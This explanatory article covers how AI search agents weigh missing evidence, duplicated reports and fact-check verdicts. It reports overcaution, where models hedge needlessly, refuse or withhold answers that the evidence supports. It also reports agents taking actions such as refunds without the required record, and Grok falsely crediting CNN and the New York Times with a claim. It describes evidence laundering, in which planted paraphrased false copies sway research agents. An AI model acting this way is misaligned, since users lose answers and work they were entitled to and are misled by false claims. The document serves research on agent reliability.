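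An agent that counts repetitions of the same evidence as separate evidence becomes overconfident. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated 16 reports that all came from one piece of evidence. A method that treated the reports as independent gave ranges that contained the true value 40% of the time, compared with 86% for a method that tracked where each report came from. When all 16 reports had separate origins, both methods gave ranges that contained the true value 93% of the time.

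### The Evidence Laundering study

Ruihua Zhou and colleagues studied this mistake in research agents in *Evidence Laundering* (2026). According to Yang and colleagues, the agents treated paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support. Zhou's team reduced the effect with a provenance gate, a filter that groups pages with the same underlying structure and counts each group as one source.

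The gate relies on the copies sharing a template. When Yang and colleagues tested it with eight false copies in the index that did not share one, the model Qwen2.5-7B switched to the false answer on 59.4% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 58.8% without the gate. Anyone with a language model can produce copies that share no template, so the gate is mainly useful against careless or automated copying.

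Metales and colleagues measured how copies of a report affect whether models accept its claim. They used false claims about invented people, so the models had little evidence besides the reports. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, another small model, the share rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after one report.

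Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of claims after one report and 76% after three identical ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, as paraphrases would be. When a note explained that the identical reports were reprints of one agency story, it accepted none of the claims, even true ones. This overcorrects, because three copies of a report should count as much as one. Newer models may do better in both cases.

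Running several agents doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same pages. In one experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared a feed accepted rumours more than half the time. This was true both when they took a majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

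### Tracing reports to their origin

The agent should ask where each page's support for the claim originally comes from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls this the page's evidence root. Two pages probably share a root if they credit the same source, use nearly the same wording, or contain the same specific figures or quotations. Separate interviews, measurements or datasets are separate roots, but an aggregator has no root of its own.

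Suppose the agent finds five pages about the factory fire. A national newspaper credits a news agency, the agency credits the local site, and two aggregators summarise the newspaper, so these four pages all depend on the local site. The root is whatever the local site's reporter relied on, which could be a conversation with the fire service or an anonymous post.

Attributions can be false, so the agent should open the source that a page credits. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* reported that after the activist Charlie Kirk was shot dead in Utah in September 2025, the chatbot Grok named a retired Canadian banker as the suspected gunman and attributed this to outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*. Neither had reported it. Searching CNN's website would have been a good way to check the attribution. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*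 (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to a message even when the attribution is unverified.

When pages give no attribution, the agent can compare their details. Metales and colleagues calculated what share of the names, numbers and quotations in a later report were missing from an earlier one, and treated the later report as a copy if the share was below 40%. This caught 91% of the articles that the language model phi4 had reworded, and 74% when phi4 had added invented details. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of ordinary articles that shared a source, because journalists who rewrite an agency story usually add names and figures of their own. New details are therefore weak evidence of independent reporting.

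For suspicious websites, Mustafayev suggests asking who registered the domain and when, whether the site publishes anything original, and whether many supposed outlets share a template.

After grouping the pages, the agent should normally count each root once, but it should keep the other pages. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that Cochrane's handbook has reviewers link all the reports of one medical study and keep the useful information in each. A reprint can also be some evidence in itself if the publisher checks stories first, but it adds none if the publisher is an aggregator that copies everything. Suppose a newspaper phones the fire service before reprinting a story, and so reprints 60% of true stories and 10% of false ones. Its reprint is six times as likely if the story is true as if it is false.

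People also make false accusations of copying. Engel points out in *Dependence Falsification in Group Deliberation* that manipulators often accuse scientists or news outlets of copying falsehoods from one another, because it is rational to discount sources that copy. An agent should therefore look for signs of copying before it treats several sources as one, rather than rely on a user's assertion that the media all repeat the same story.

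### When the user is the source

A user who asks about the factory fire may have read the same post the agent found, in which case the user's belief isn't independent confirmation. The agent should ask how the user knows, because someone who was at the factory is a separate source even if their account appears nowhere on the web.

An agent can easily count the user's claim twice. If it starts from the 40% of users' claims that are true, it has already counted the fact that a user made the claim. It should then move from 40% only for something that sets this user apart, such as having seen the fire.

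Suppose that 80% of users who say they saw a fatal accident at work are right. If the town has no newspaper, the agent might have only a 20% chance of finding a report of a real accident, and finding nothing lowers the probability that the user is right to 76%. If the town has a newspaper and the agent has read it, that chance might be 90%, and finding nothing lowers the probability to 29%. The agent should conclude from finding nothing that the user is probably wrong only if it would almost certainly have found a report of a real accident.

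Even then, the witness may be honest but partly wrong. A worker who watched an ambulance take three colleagues away saw the fire but may only have heard later that they died. Perhaps they survived, and the newspaper's editor did not think the fire was worth a story. The agent should ask which parts the user saw, and judge the fire and the deaths separately.

Repeating a claim does not add evidence for it. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) describes a study of seven language models whose seemingly reliable answers could become unstable after a user repeated a false claim. A new detail, such as a photograph or the name of the hospital, is more useful because the agent may be able to check it.

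The agent usually can't verify who the user is, and some users lie to get something. How much this matters depends on the request. The agent can explain how to claim compensation for a workplace injury without confirming that the injury happened. It needs much better evidence before it helps write an article that accuses a factory owner of causing three deaths.

### Private events

Suppose a user says that her employer dismissed her on Friday. News outlets almost never report ordinary dismissals, so the agent will almost certainly find no report even if she is telling the truth. Say the agent thinks her claim is 90% likely, and has a 1% chance of finding a report if the claim is true and no chance if it is false. Finding nothing then lowers the probability only to 89.9%, so there is little point in searching.

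If no web page connects her with the company, the agent must not infer that she is lying or that she never worked there. It also can't infer from a lack of public complaints that her employer treated her properly. Most people who lose a job or suffer harassment never publish anything about it.

The agent can draw conclusions about any part of the story that should be public. If she says that the company announced 400 redundancies on the same day, local outlets would probably have covered them. Finding no report would be evidence against the announcement, but hardly any evidence against her own dismissal, because she may have misunderstood what her manager told her about the other redundancies.

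Some private events leave official records. A marriage, for example, normally appears in a civil register, but many registers are closed to the public or not online. If the agent can search one, it should check whether the register's coverage is complete, as with any other list.

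## Wording the conclusion

After estimating how probable a claim is, an agent has to report its estimate to the user. Automated fact-checkers usually report one of three or four fixed verdicts, which leave out much of what a reader needs to judge a search that found nothing.

### The four verdicts

In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a fact-checking agent that searches the web and returns one of four verdicts, which its instructions define roughly as follows.

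| Verdict | When the agent should use it |
|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence confirms the core of the claim directly and sufficiently, even if the wording differs slightly |
| Refuted | The best evidence directly contradicts the core of the claim, or establishes that an important part of it is false |
| Not enough information | The evidence can neither verify nor falsify the claim, because the claim is too vague, the evidence is too indirect, or the agent can't find reliable evidence |
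| Conflicting evidence | Some credible evidence supports the core of the claim, some contradicts it, and nothing resolves the conflict |

The paper adds that "not enough information" does not imply that a claim is false. That verdict is often correct. Medical experts gave it to 423 of the 750 health claims in one of the datasets the paper uses.

Other systems define their verdicts differently. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses three and puts unresolved conflicts under "not enough information". For its main tests, it also merges the three into "supported" and "not supported". Two verdicts may be enough for scoring a system, but an agent should avoid "not supported" in a reply, because the reader can't tell whether a source contradicts the claim or no source mentions it.

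A verdict of "not enough information" also depends on where someone looked. In SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, the equivalent label means only that a collection of 5,183 research abstracts contains nothing for or against the claim. OpenFC's developers left out claims with that label, since the web might contain evidence that the abstracts lack.

The same verdict can cover very different probabilities. In the earlier example, the coup was 12% likely and the killing 49% likely after the search found nothing. An agent that answered "not enough information" to both would hide that difference.

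A single verdict can also hide which part of a claim is wrong. ElementCheck marks a complex sentence as refuted if the evidence refutes any part of it. If a claim says the factory fire killed three workers on Tuesday, but it killed them on Monday, "refuted" would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether three people died.

### LLMpedia's rule against refuting from silence

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. Another model checked claims from samples of the articles against Wikipedia and selected websites, and labeled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". Its instructions allow "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim. For example, the claim that a school was founded in 1920 is labeled "refuted" if the evidence shows it was founded in 1850, but "insufficient"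 if the evidence shows only that the school is in Paris.

In articles by GPT-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the checker found on average 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. Without the rule, it would have treated silence as contradiction and called about 32% of the claims false. The checker read only one Wikipedia article per subject, and no such article is meant to record everything about its subject.

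Even with the rule in its instructions, the checker sometimes labeled a claim "refuted" when the evidence just didn't mention it. Saeed and Razniewski therefore added a program that changed "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the checker's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention". The program changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts. A human annotator who reviewed verdicts based on Wikipedia agreed least often with "refuted". Saeed and Razniewski reported 82% agreement for those verdicts, but their totals imply that it was no higher than 73%.

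An insufficient verdict does not show that a claim is true. Saeed and Razniewski had models write an article about one subject, then articles about the subjects it linked to, and so on. As GPT-5-mini's articles got further from the first subject, the share of insufficient claims rose from 4% to 43%, while the share of refuted claims never exceeded 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model did not make more false claims about the more distant subjects. That conclusion goes too far, because Wikipedia is least likely to contain evidence against a false claim when it barely covers the subject.

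The rule is too strict when a source has complete coverage. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, ask whether any paper at a 2024 conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. They imagine the same list of titles, none containing the phrase, with three different descriptions:

- If the list is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown.
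- If it is the official index of the main track, the answer is still unknown, because the paper could be in another track.
- If it is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no.

Over-closure is answering "no" when the source doesn't completely cover the question, and under-closure is answering "unknown" when it does. LLMpedia's rule would lead to under-closure when the source is the official index of the whole conference.

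On a reasonable reading of the instructions, a complete index does contradict the claim, since a list of all the titles rules out any others. A defender of the rule could rely on that reading, but LLMpedia's program would reverse the verdict if the checker explained that the index "does not mention" the phrase.

Writing the exception into the rule is safer. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) does this by listing the kinds of fact for which a record is complete. A missing fact of a listed kind counts as false, and any other missing fact counts as unknown. In one example, a record shows that a software service passed its tests but includes no approval to deploy it. If the record lists every approval, the service lacks approval; otherwise, whether it has approval is unknown.

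Neither scheme has a verdict for the factory fire, which the town newspaper didn't report but very probably would have if it had happened. The newspaper isn't a complete list of fires, but the lack of a report still lowered the probability of the fire from 40% to about 6%. An agent should use "refuted" only when a source contradicts the claim or a complete source omits it, and give a probability in cases like this one.

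### A template for an uncorroborated claim

A reply about a claim that the agent could not confirm needs five pieces of information.

| What to include | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| What the agent searched, and when | To notice a source it left out, or to repeat the search later |
| What it found | To see any partial, indirect or contrary evidence |
| Whether a report was to be expected | To judge how much the silence counts |
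| How probable the claim now is | To decide what to do |
| What would change the conclusion | To know where to look next, and when to ask again |

The conclusion should come first, since many people read no further. For the factory fire, the reply could be:

> A fire probably did not kill three workers at the factory last Tuesday. I put the chance at 6% or less. Today I read every local story published on the town newspaper's website since Wednesday, and none mentions such a fire. The paper did report a shop fire in which nobody was hurt, so it would very probably have reported three deaths. The story may come from a fire that killed three workers at a textile factory in another province the week before. The fire service's log should settle the question when it is updated next month.

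The agent leaves failed search queries out of its reply because they would make the search look more thorough without adding evidence. It can keep them in its log for anyone who asks.

### Four rewrites

The details and probabilities in these examples are invented.

#### A celebrity death an hour old

A user asks whether an actor has died, as a post claimed an hour ago. A careless agent answers, "This is a hoax. She is alive." A better reply is:

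> I can't confirm that she has died. The report is probably false, but it is too early to be sure. At 15:10, an hour after the first post I could find, no news agency had reported her death, and neither her family nor her agent had confirmed or denied it. Families often wait several hours before they announce a death. I'd put the chance that the report is true at about one in seven. If nobody has confirmed it by tomorrow, it is almost certainly false.

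Suppose 20% of such posts are true. If this one is true, there is a 50% chance that a search an hour after it was posted will find neither a confirmation nor a denial. If it is false, that chance is 80%. Finding neither therefore lowers the probability that the post is true from 20% to 14%. By the next day the two chances might be 1% and 30%, and finding neither would then lower the probability to below 1%. The reply should include the time of the search, because someone may read or forward it much later.

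#### A massacre under a blackout

An exile television channel, citing an unnamed doctor, reports that soldiers killed 200 people in a city that went offline last night. A careless agent answers, "There is no evidence of a massacre." A better reply is:

> I can't tell yet. One exile channel has reported it, citing an unnamed doctor. By noon today I had found no confirmation from another outlet or a human rights group, but the city has been offline since last night, so I would expect almost none even if the report is true. I'd put the chance at roughly 30%, mainly because the army has killed protesters during earlier blackouts. Accounts from hospitals or people leaving the city would be the best evidence, and it's worth checking again when the connection returns.

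The careless answer is literally false, since a doctor's testimony is evidence, though perhaps weak. It also implies that the search could have found more. Finding no confirmation barely changes the claim's probability, as on the first day of Iran's blackout.

#### A law missing from the official gazette

A user has heard that parliament passed a law in March banning private e-scooters from 1 May. An overcautious agent answers, "I could not find such a law, but it may exist. Please consult a lawyer." A better reply is:

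> No law passed in March banned private e-scooters nationwide from 1 May. A national law here takes effect only after the official gazette publishes it. I read the contents list of every issue from 1 March to 1 May, and the full text of each law that could have changed the traffic rules. None of them bans e-scooters. Your city could still have its own ban, because the gazette does not publish city rules.

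Here the agent can answer no without giving a probability. It read the contents lists because a search for "e-scooter" would miss a law about "personal mobility devices", and it read the texts because a ban might not appear in the title of a long traffic law. In the last sentence of its reply, the agent tells the user where the gazette's coverage ends.

If the agent later learns that the online gazette omits some supplements, it should change its answer back to "unknown", even though the pages it read haven't changed. ClosureBench includes conversations like this, where the facts stay the same and only the statement about what information is complete changes.

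#### An obscure biographical detail

A user asks whether a little-known engineer spent a year studying in Vienna in the 1920s. A careless agent answers, "This appears to be false, as no biography mentions it." A better reply is:

> I couldn't confirm it, but I have no particular reason to doubt it. I read her obituary and two short biographical entries. None of them describes her education in detail, so they would probably leave out a year abroad. The university's enrolment records should settle it.

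If the claim was 60% likely and the agent had a 5% chance of finding a mention if it was true, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 59%. LLMpedia's rule gives the right answer here. If one of the entries had listed her as working in Prague for the whole decade, the agent could have reported a contradiction.

### What developers ask of their models

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, instructs the model not to confirm or deny events after its training cutoff without searching. The prompts for later models, described above, contain the same instruction.

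According to the prompt, a model that can search should search again if the results are off target, use what it finds to answer, and keep any caveats brief. This advice is sensible, but the prompt has no guidance on what to conclude when a search finds nothing.

Anthropic may cover this in instructions it does not publish. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about its instructions and got the answer that its guidelines for web search and citation come in separate blocks, outside the published prompt. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one is more credible because the model also described detailed rules for a tool that the published prompt no longer mentions.

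Another line in the Opus 4.7 prompt encourages too much hedging. It tells the model to say when it is not "absolutely certain" that something it recalls is true and relevant. A model that followed this literally would add a caveat to almost every answer. Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document describing the character the company wants Claude to have, instead calls for calibrated confidence and lists needless caveats among the signs of excessive caution.

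OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its first version, from May 2024, ranked replies from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. On that ranking, ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture was the worst kind of reply. The same version, which OpenAI has since revised, advised models not to express confidence as a number unless the user asked. That advice is hard to reconcile with research on how people interpret words such as "likely".

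### Hedging everything

An agent that answers "I can't be sure" to every question will rarely be wrong, but it will not be much use. Belardinelli and colleagues measured one form of this fault. They gave six models records and asked them to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. The prompt stated what was complete, so the models did not have to work that out. When the record already justified a denial, Llama 4 Scout asked for more information 46% of the time and Mistral Small 39%. Three other models did so in 21% to 23% of cases. Llama 4 Maverick never did, which shows that the task was possible.

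Vague wording also leaves readers to supply their own probabilities. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

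Readers can misinterpret probability words even when a report defines them in advance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues tested the panel's vocabulary in 24 countries and found that readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the words. An agent can also put a number beside its words, as in "probably false (about a 10% chance that it is true)".

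In experiments published in 2020 by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, expressing uncertainty as a numerical range reduced readers' trust only slightly, while expressing it in words reduced trust more. The experiments were about facts and statistics in the news, not chatbots, but they are a good reason to prefer a range to a string of qualifications.

The phrase "no evidence" is particularly confusing because writers use it both when researchers have looked and found nothing and when nobody has looked. In April 2020 the World Health Organization said there was "no evidence" that people with antibodies to Covid-19 were protected from a second infection. This caused alarm, and the organisation soon clarified that it expected most infected people to develop some protection. It had meant that studies had not yet settled the question.

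An agent should describe its search instead of writing "no evidence". Readers can use the description, since people in Oaksford and Hahn's experiment gave more weight to negative results when there were more tests.

### Costs should change the advice, not the probability

Suppose a user has heard that a nearby chemical plant is leaking gas. The agent finds no confirmation and thinks there is a 10% chance that the claim is true. Staying indoors when there is no leak would do 1 unit of harm, while going out during a leak would do 100. Going out therefore has an expected harm of 10 units (10% of 100), and staying in has an expected harm of 0.9 (90% of 1). The agent should advise the user to stay indoors but still say that there is probably no leak.

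In general, let p be the probability of the claim, D the harm of wrongly treating it as false, and C the harm of wrongly treating it as true. Treating the claim as false does less expected harm only if p × D is smaller than (1 − p) × C, that is, if p is below C / (C + D). For the gas leak, that threshold is 1 in 101, or about 1%.

Potential harm can also be a reason not to act on a claim that is probably true. Suppose an editor asks whether to print that a factory owner had locked the fire exits, and the agent thinks the claim is 90% likely to be true. If printing a false accusation would do 100 units of harm and holding back a true one would do 5, the expected harm is 10 units from printing and 4.5 from waiting. The agent should advise the editor to wait for more evidence, but it should not overstate its doubt about the claim.

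The agent should give the user its real probability of a gas leak, even if saying 50% seems safer. A hospital manager may read the same answer and need an accurate number, because moving patients could kill some of them. A careful user would also allow for the danger twice, once in the inflated number and once in their own decision. And if an agent adjusts its probabilities for every danger, nobody can check whether it is well calibrated.

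For the same reason, a fixed link between verdicts and actions works only in simple cases. ClosureBench requires models to approve a request when a claim is true, deny it when the claim is false and ask for more information when it is unknown. This works in a test, but in real use, asking takes time. If an agent can't find out whether a software update has approval, and a bad update could shut down a hospital's records, it should refuse to install the update while it waits for an answer. It should tell the user that the approval is unknown, not that it was denied.

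## Testing how agents treat missing evidence

An agent can't word its conclusion well unless it knows when missing evidence justifies a "no". Researchers have long tested whether language models abstain when they should. *RefusalBench* (2025) traces this testing to SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 dataset in which some passages don't contain the answer to the question. In such tests, abstaining is always correct when the answer is missing, so they can't detect under-closure, where an agent abstains even though the missing evidence justifies a "no".

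### The same list with different coverage

Min and colleagues designed CROWN-QA, published in August 2026, to measure over-closure and under-closure together. Its main part has 2,500 pairs of examples like the earlier one about conference titles, on subjects such as student records and drug contraindications. Both examples in a pair show the same list, but the right answer is "no" for one and "unknown" for the other, because the list covers everything the question asks about in only one of them. Half of the lists in the "unknown" examples are partial, and the other half are complete for something else, such as a single track of a conference.

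The over-closure rate is the share of "unknown" examples that a model answers with "no". The under-closure rate is the share of "no" examples that it answers with "unknown". A model can reduce either rate to zero by always giving the same answer, so Min and colleagues also count the pairs in which a model gets both examples right. Always giving the same answer gets no pairs right, and random guessing gets a quarter of them.

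They tested three fairly small models with seven prompts. Each cell below gives, as percentages, the over-closure rate, the under-closure rate and the share of pairs with both answers right.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 37 / 22 / 43 | 41 / 12 / 48 | 76 / 1 / 23 |
| States the rule about coverage | 27 / 13 / 60 | 13 / 20 / 67 | 45 / 5 / 51 |
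| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28 / 4 / 68 | 12 / 8 / 80 | 25 / 5 / 71 |
| Rule, with "unknown" as the default | 13 / 31 / 57 | 12 / 22 / 66 | 31 / 7 / 62 |
| Rule, with a second look at the answer | 9 / 42 / 49 | 17 / 13 / 70 | 52 / 2 / 47 |
| Form for describing the coverage | 20 / 14 / 66 | 13 / 11 / 76 | 56 / 2 / 43 |
| Form, with step-by-step reasoning | 25 / 4 / 72 | 18 / 7 / 76 | 40 / 2 / 58 |

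Without guidance, all three models erred towards "no". Compared with no guidance, stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning together reduced both kinds of error for Qwen and Haiku, and tripled the share of pairs that Gemma got right. Some other prompts reduced one kind of error but increased the other. For example, asking Qwen to take a second look cut its over-closure from 27% to 9% but raised its under-closure from 13% to 42%. Min and colleagues conclude that prompts shift errors from one kind to the other instead of removing them, which is too pessimistic about combining the rule with step-by-step reasoning.

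No prompt fixed the models' failure to recognize when the kind of source implied a partial list. Some examples state whether the list is complete. In others, the model has to infer this from the kind of source, as a reader would assume that a newsletter doesn't list every event in town. With the four main prompts, the models were right at least 82% of the time when the kind of source implied a complete list, but at most 28% of the time when it implied a partial one. Even with the rule and step-by-step reasoning, they got only 6% to 15% of the pairs right when they had to infer coverage, compared with 95% to 100% when the text stated it.

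The right answers come from how the researchers generated the examples, not from human readers, so people might also mistake some of the partial sources for complete ones. That is unlikely to explain the whole failure, since Gemma never answered "unknown" to these examples with three of the four prompts. The failure matters for search agents because search results are seldom labeled as partial.

When the models filled in the form, between 45% and 72% of their wrong answers started with a mistaken description of the source's coverage. Fewer started with a misreading of the question or a wrong final step.

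The researchers also built 533 sets of examples from real conference proceedings and drug labels. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku was right about every complete index of titles, 98% of the indexes that covered only one of the two collections in question, and only 28% of the partial lists. Qwen, given the rule alone, answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings. That answer was right for all the inadequate lists and wrong for all the complete ones, so Qwen would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of unanswerable questions.

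### Whether to keep a remembered answer

When a search finds nothing, an agent may still remember an answer from its training. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) tested what happens to such answers. The researchers gave six models difficult questions from BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, with four attempts at each. Answering from memory, the models got an average of 26.1% of the questions right at least once. When the models could search a library with every document supporting the right answer removed, the average fell to 6.2%. One model, MiniMax M2.5, dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%.

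The paper argues that a robust agent should discount uninformative results and keep a plausible answer when a search finds no support for it. Developers sometimes choose the opposite rule. In one version of their experiment, Chandradevan and colleagues told agents to answer "unknown" unless they found supporting evidence.

The drop from 26.1% to 6.2% overstates the harm from searching. The prompt for answering from memory told models to make their best guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. Abstentions counted as wrong answers, so some agents may have lost points for following the prompt. Others were probably misled by documents still in the library that looked relevant but weren't.

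Neither rule is right in every case, because a remembered answer is a claim like any other. Suppose an agent thinks its answer is 60% likely to be right, and that a search never confirms a wrong answer. If the search would have confirmed a right answer 90% of the time, finding no confirmation lowers the probability to 13%, and the agent should give the answer up. If the search would have confirmed a right answer only 20% of the time, the probability is still 55%.

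In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiment, no search could have confirmed the right answer, so finding nothing was not evidence against it. But the agents didn't know that the documents were gone. An agent that expected search to work normally had good reason to become less confident in the answer.

An agent's memory is also too unreliable to state as fact. In the experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong more often than right when it relied only on memory. Memory is least useful for things that change. ChatGPT, for example, denied Maduro's capture because its memory of who governed Venezuela was outdated. For a settled fact, such as where a dead poet was born, the agent can give the answer it remembers, say that its search did not confirm it, and state how likely the answer is to be right.

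The opposite mistake is to keep a wrong answer after finding evidence against it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a way to test this. Each agent starts with a wrong answer, usually one the same model gave from memory. In some runs the agent searches without help. In others the researchers put the page with the right answer at the top of the first search results, or add a decisive passage to the agent's instructions. Comparing these runs can indicate whether the agent fails to find the evidence, open it or believe it. Some agents receive a neutral passage instead, because an agent that drops its answer after reading something irrelevant is not correcting itself.

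### Verdicts without evidence

Fact-checking systems also reach verdicts when they should abstain. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) took 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. They removed the evidence for each claim and left only passages written for other claims on related topics. They tested two single models and two procedures in which some models proposed quotations and another model audited them.

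Each of the four systems still reached a verdict on 21 to 43 of the 300 claims, or 7% to 14%. Of their 127 verdicts, 89 were "refuted", although the sample contained equal numbers of supported and refuted claims. One system refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. It quoted an unrelated passage that mentioned a prank website called React 365 as proof that the claim came from a prank website.

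Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts matched the fact-checkers' own, so they are not all errors. Always answering "refuted" would have matched only 35%. The models may have memorized some of the claims, and some of the unrelated passages may have been relevant after all.

The larger of the two single models reached half as many verdicts without evidence as the smaller one, but it was also too cautious when it had the evidence. In that case, it answered "not enough information" to 151 claims and got 156 right, while the smaller model gave that answer to 93 and got 186 right. One claim named two men who were jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men, so the larger model declined to decide. As with some of the prompts in CROWN-QA, the larger model was more cautious in general but no better at telling when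 it had enough evidence.

Comparing an agent's answers with an answer key can hide its failure to abstain when evidence is missing. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026) tested a Qwen model on 160 questions about event logs, with the decisive entry in each log replaced by "WITHHELD". The rest of the log was compatible with more than one answer. The model abstained properly only once, but 72 of its answers matched the hidden key, so a test that checked only for matches would have scored it at 45%. Yang and colleagues similarly found that deleting the primary evidence made the models they tested abstain only 5 to 10 percentage points more often.

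### Search errors and judgement errors

When an automated fact-checker answers "not enough information", its developers may assume that the search failed. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* by following the evidence from the collection to the verdict. They used 293 claims and one small model, starting with small collections that were almost certain to yield the evidence.

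The system answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that the evidence either supported or refuted. The model had all the evidence for 33 of them. It declined to decide on 15 and reached a verdict on the other 18, but the system's validation rules overturned those verdicts. One rule required an extra check of claims that reported what someone had said. It applied this check to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

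A better search would have corrected at most one of these 34 errors. Ten models that read identical evidence all made the same kind of error, abstaining on between 8% and 38% of the claims that had a clear verdict. The researchers did not verify that this evidence was complete, so some of those abstentions may have been justified.

The researchers then replaced the small collections with the whole of Wikipedia, and the system often made the opposite error, giving another verdict to claims that should have received "not enough information". In one dataset with 34 such claims, it got 24 right with the small collection and six with all of Wikipedia. In another with 31, the number fell from 25 to eight. Some of the new verdicts may be correct, because Wikipedia may contain evidence that the people who labelled the claims missed.

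Related material seems to be the main cause of the errors. For 39 of these 65 claims, the small collections contained nothing on the subject, and the system got only one wrong. For the other 26, the collections contained sentences about a related claim, and it got 15 wrong. The system could evidently recognise when a collection had nothing on the subject, but it often mistook related material for an answer. A web search almost always returns something related, so an agent that does well on the small collections may still do badly in real use.

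### Refusals that search undoes

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun et al., 2026) tests models on 889 multi-step questions that have no proper answer because one step contains a false premise, asks for something nobody knows, or lacks necessary context. A model succeeds if it declines to answer, or asks for clarification, for the right reason. The best of ten models did so 42.9% of the time when it could search.

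Nine of the ten models did worse with search than without it. Search undid between 20% and 67% of a model's correct refusals and corrected only 4% to 17% of its other responses. All ten did best on false premises, succeeding 17% to 59% of the time, compared with only 11% to 27% on questions about unknown facts. The researchers suggest that an agent can find a page that contradicts a false premise, but not one that states that a fact is unknown. An agent checking the factory fire faces the same difficulty, because irrelevant results give it no signal to stop looking for confirmation.

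In this test, the researchers switched off extended reasoning, did not tell the models they could refuse to answer, and returned only three documents per search from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. About one in ten of the questions they checked by hand failed their quality criteria. These conditions make the absolute scores too low to apply to current products, but they don't explain why adding search made most of the models perform worse.

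### Acting without the record

Besides answering questions, an agent with the right tools can issue a refund, send a document or change a patient's record. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents establish the necessary facts before they take such actions. For example, before refunding a duplicate charge, an agent has to look up that charge and confirm that it is a duplicate. Looking up another charge for the same amount doesn't count.

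Three agents were right at least 95% of the time when the researchers described a proposed action and asked whether it should go ahead, but they succeeded at most 52% of the time when they had to investigate and act for themselves in the same cases. Asking an agent questions about missing evidence is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does.

In 43 cases, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable. The three agents became much less likely to act, but they still acted in 47% to 54% of the cases. In 65 of the 66 runs in which they acted, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record, although sometimes they may have acted before they noticed that it was missing.

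A warning in the instructions that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect, though with only 43 cases a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Surprisingly, the agents acted much less often when the user said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The number of cases in which they acted fell from between 20 and 23 to between 6 and 10. The assurance may have drawn the agents' attention to the gap, or it may have looked like an attempt to get around the rules.

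Tests of an agent's actions, like tests of its answers, can reward excessive caution. *AgentAbstain* (2026) guards against this by pairing tasks in which the agent should act with tasks in which it should hold back. It also points out that the reason to hold back may emerge only after the agent has used a tool. By then the agent may already have taken an irreversible action, and a correction in its final message would not undo the damage.

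### Two audits of chatbots and the news

In February 2026 the British fact-checker Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims just before it published its own articles on them, and again afterwards. This is a natural test of missing evidence, because the best refutation has not been published when the chatbots are first asked. In five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models. ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real.

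All the models that were wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected themselves after the fact check appeared, but two Gemini models kept describing a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product. This is a reasonable complaint, since the two may search differently. Google made the same objection and added that the Gemini models were out of date. It also retested the claims on the Gemini website and found them "consistently debunked". This reply is weaker because Full Fact's articles were online by then, so the retest can't show what Gemini would have answered before anyone had refuted the claims.

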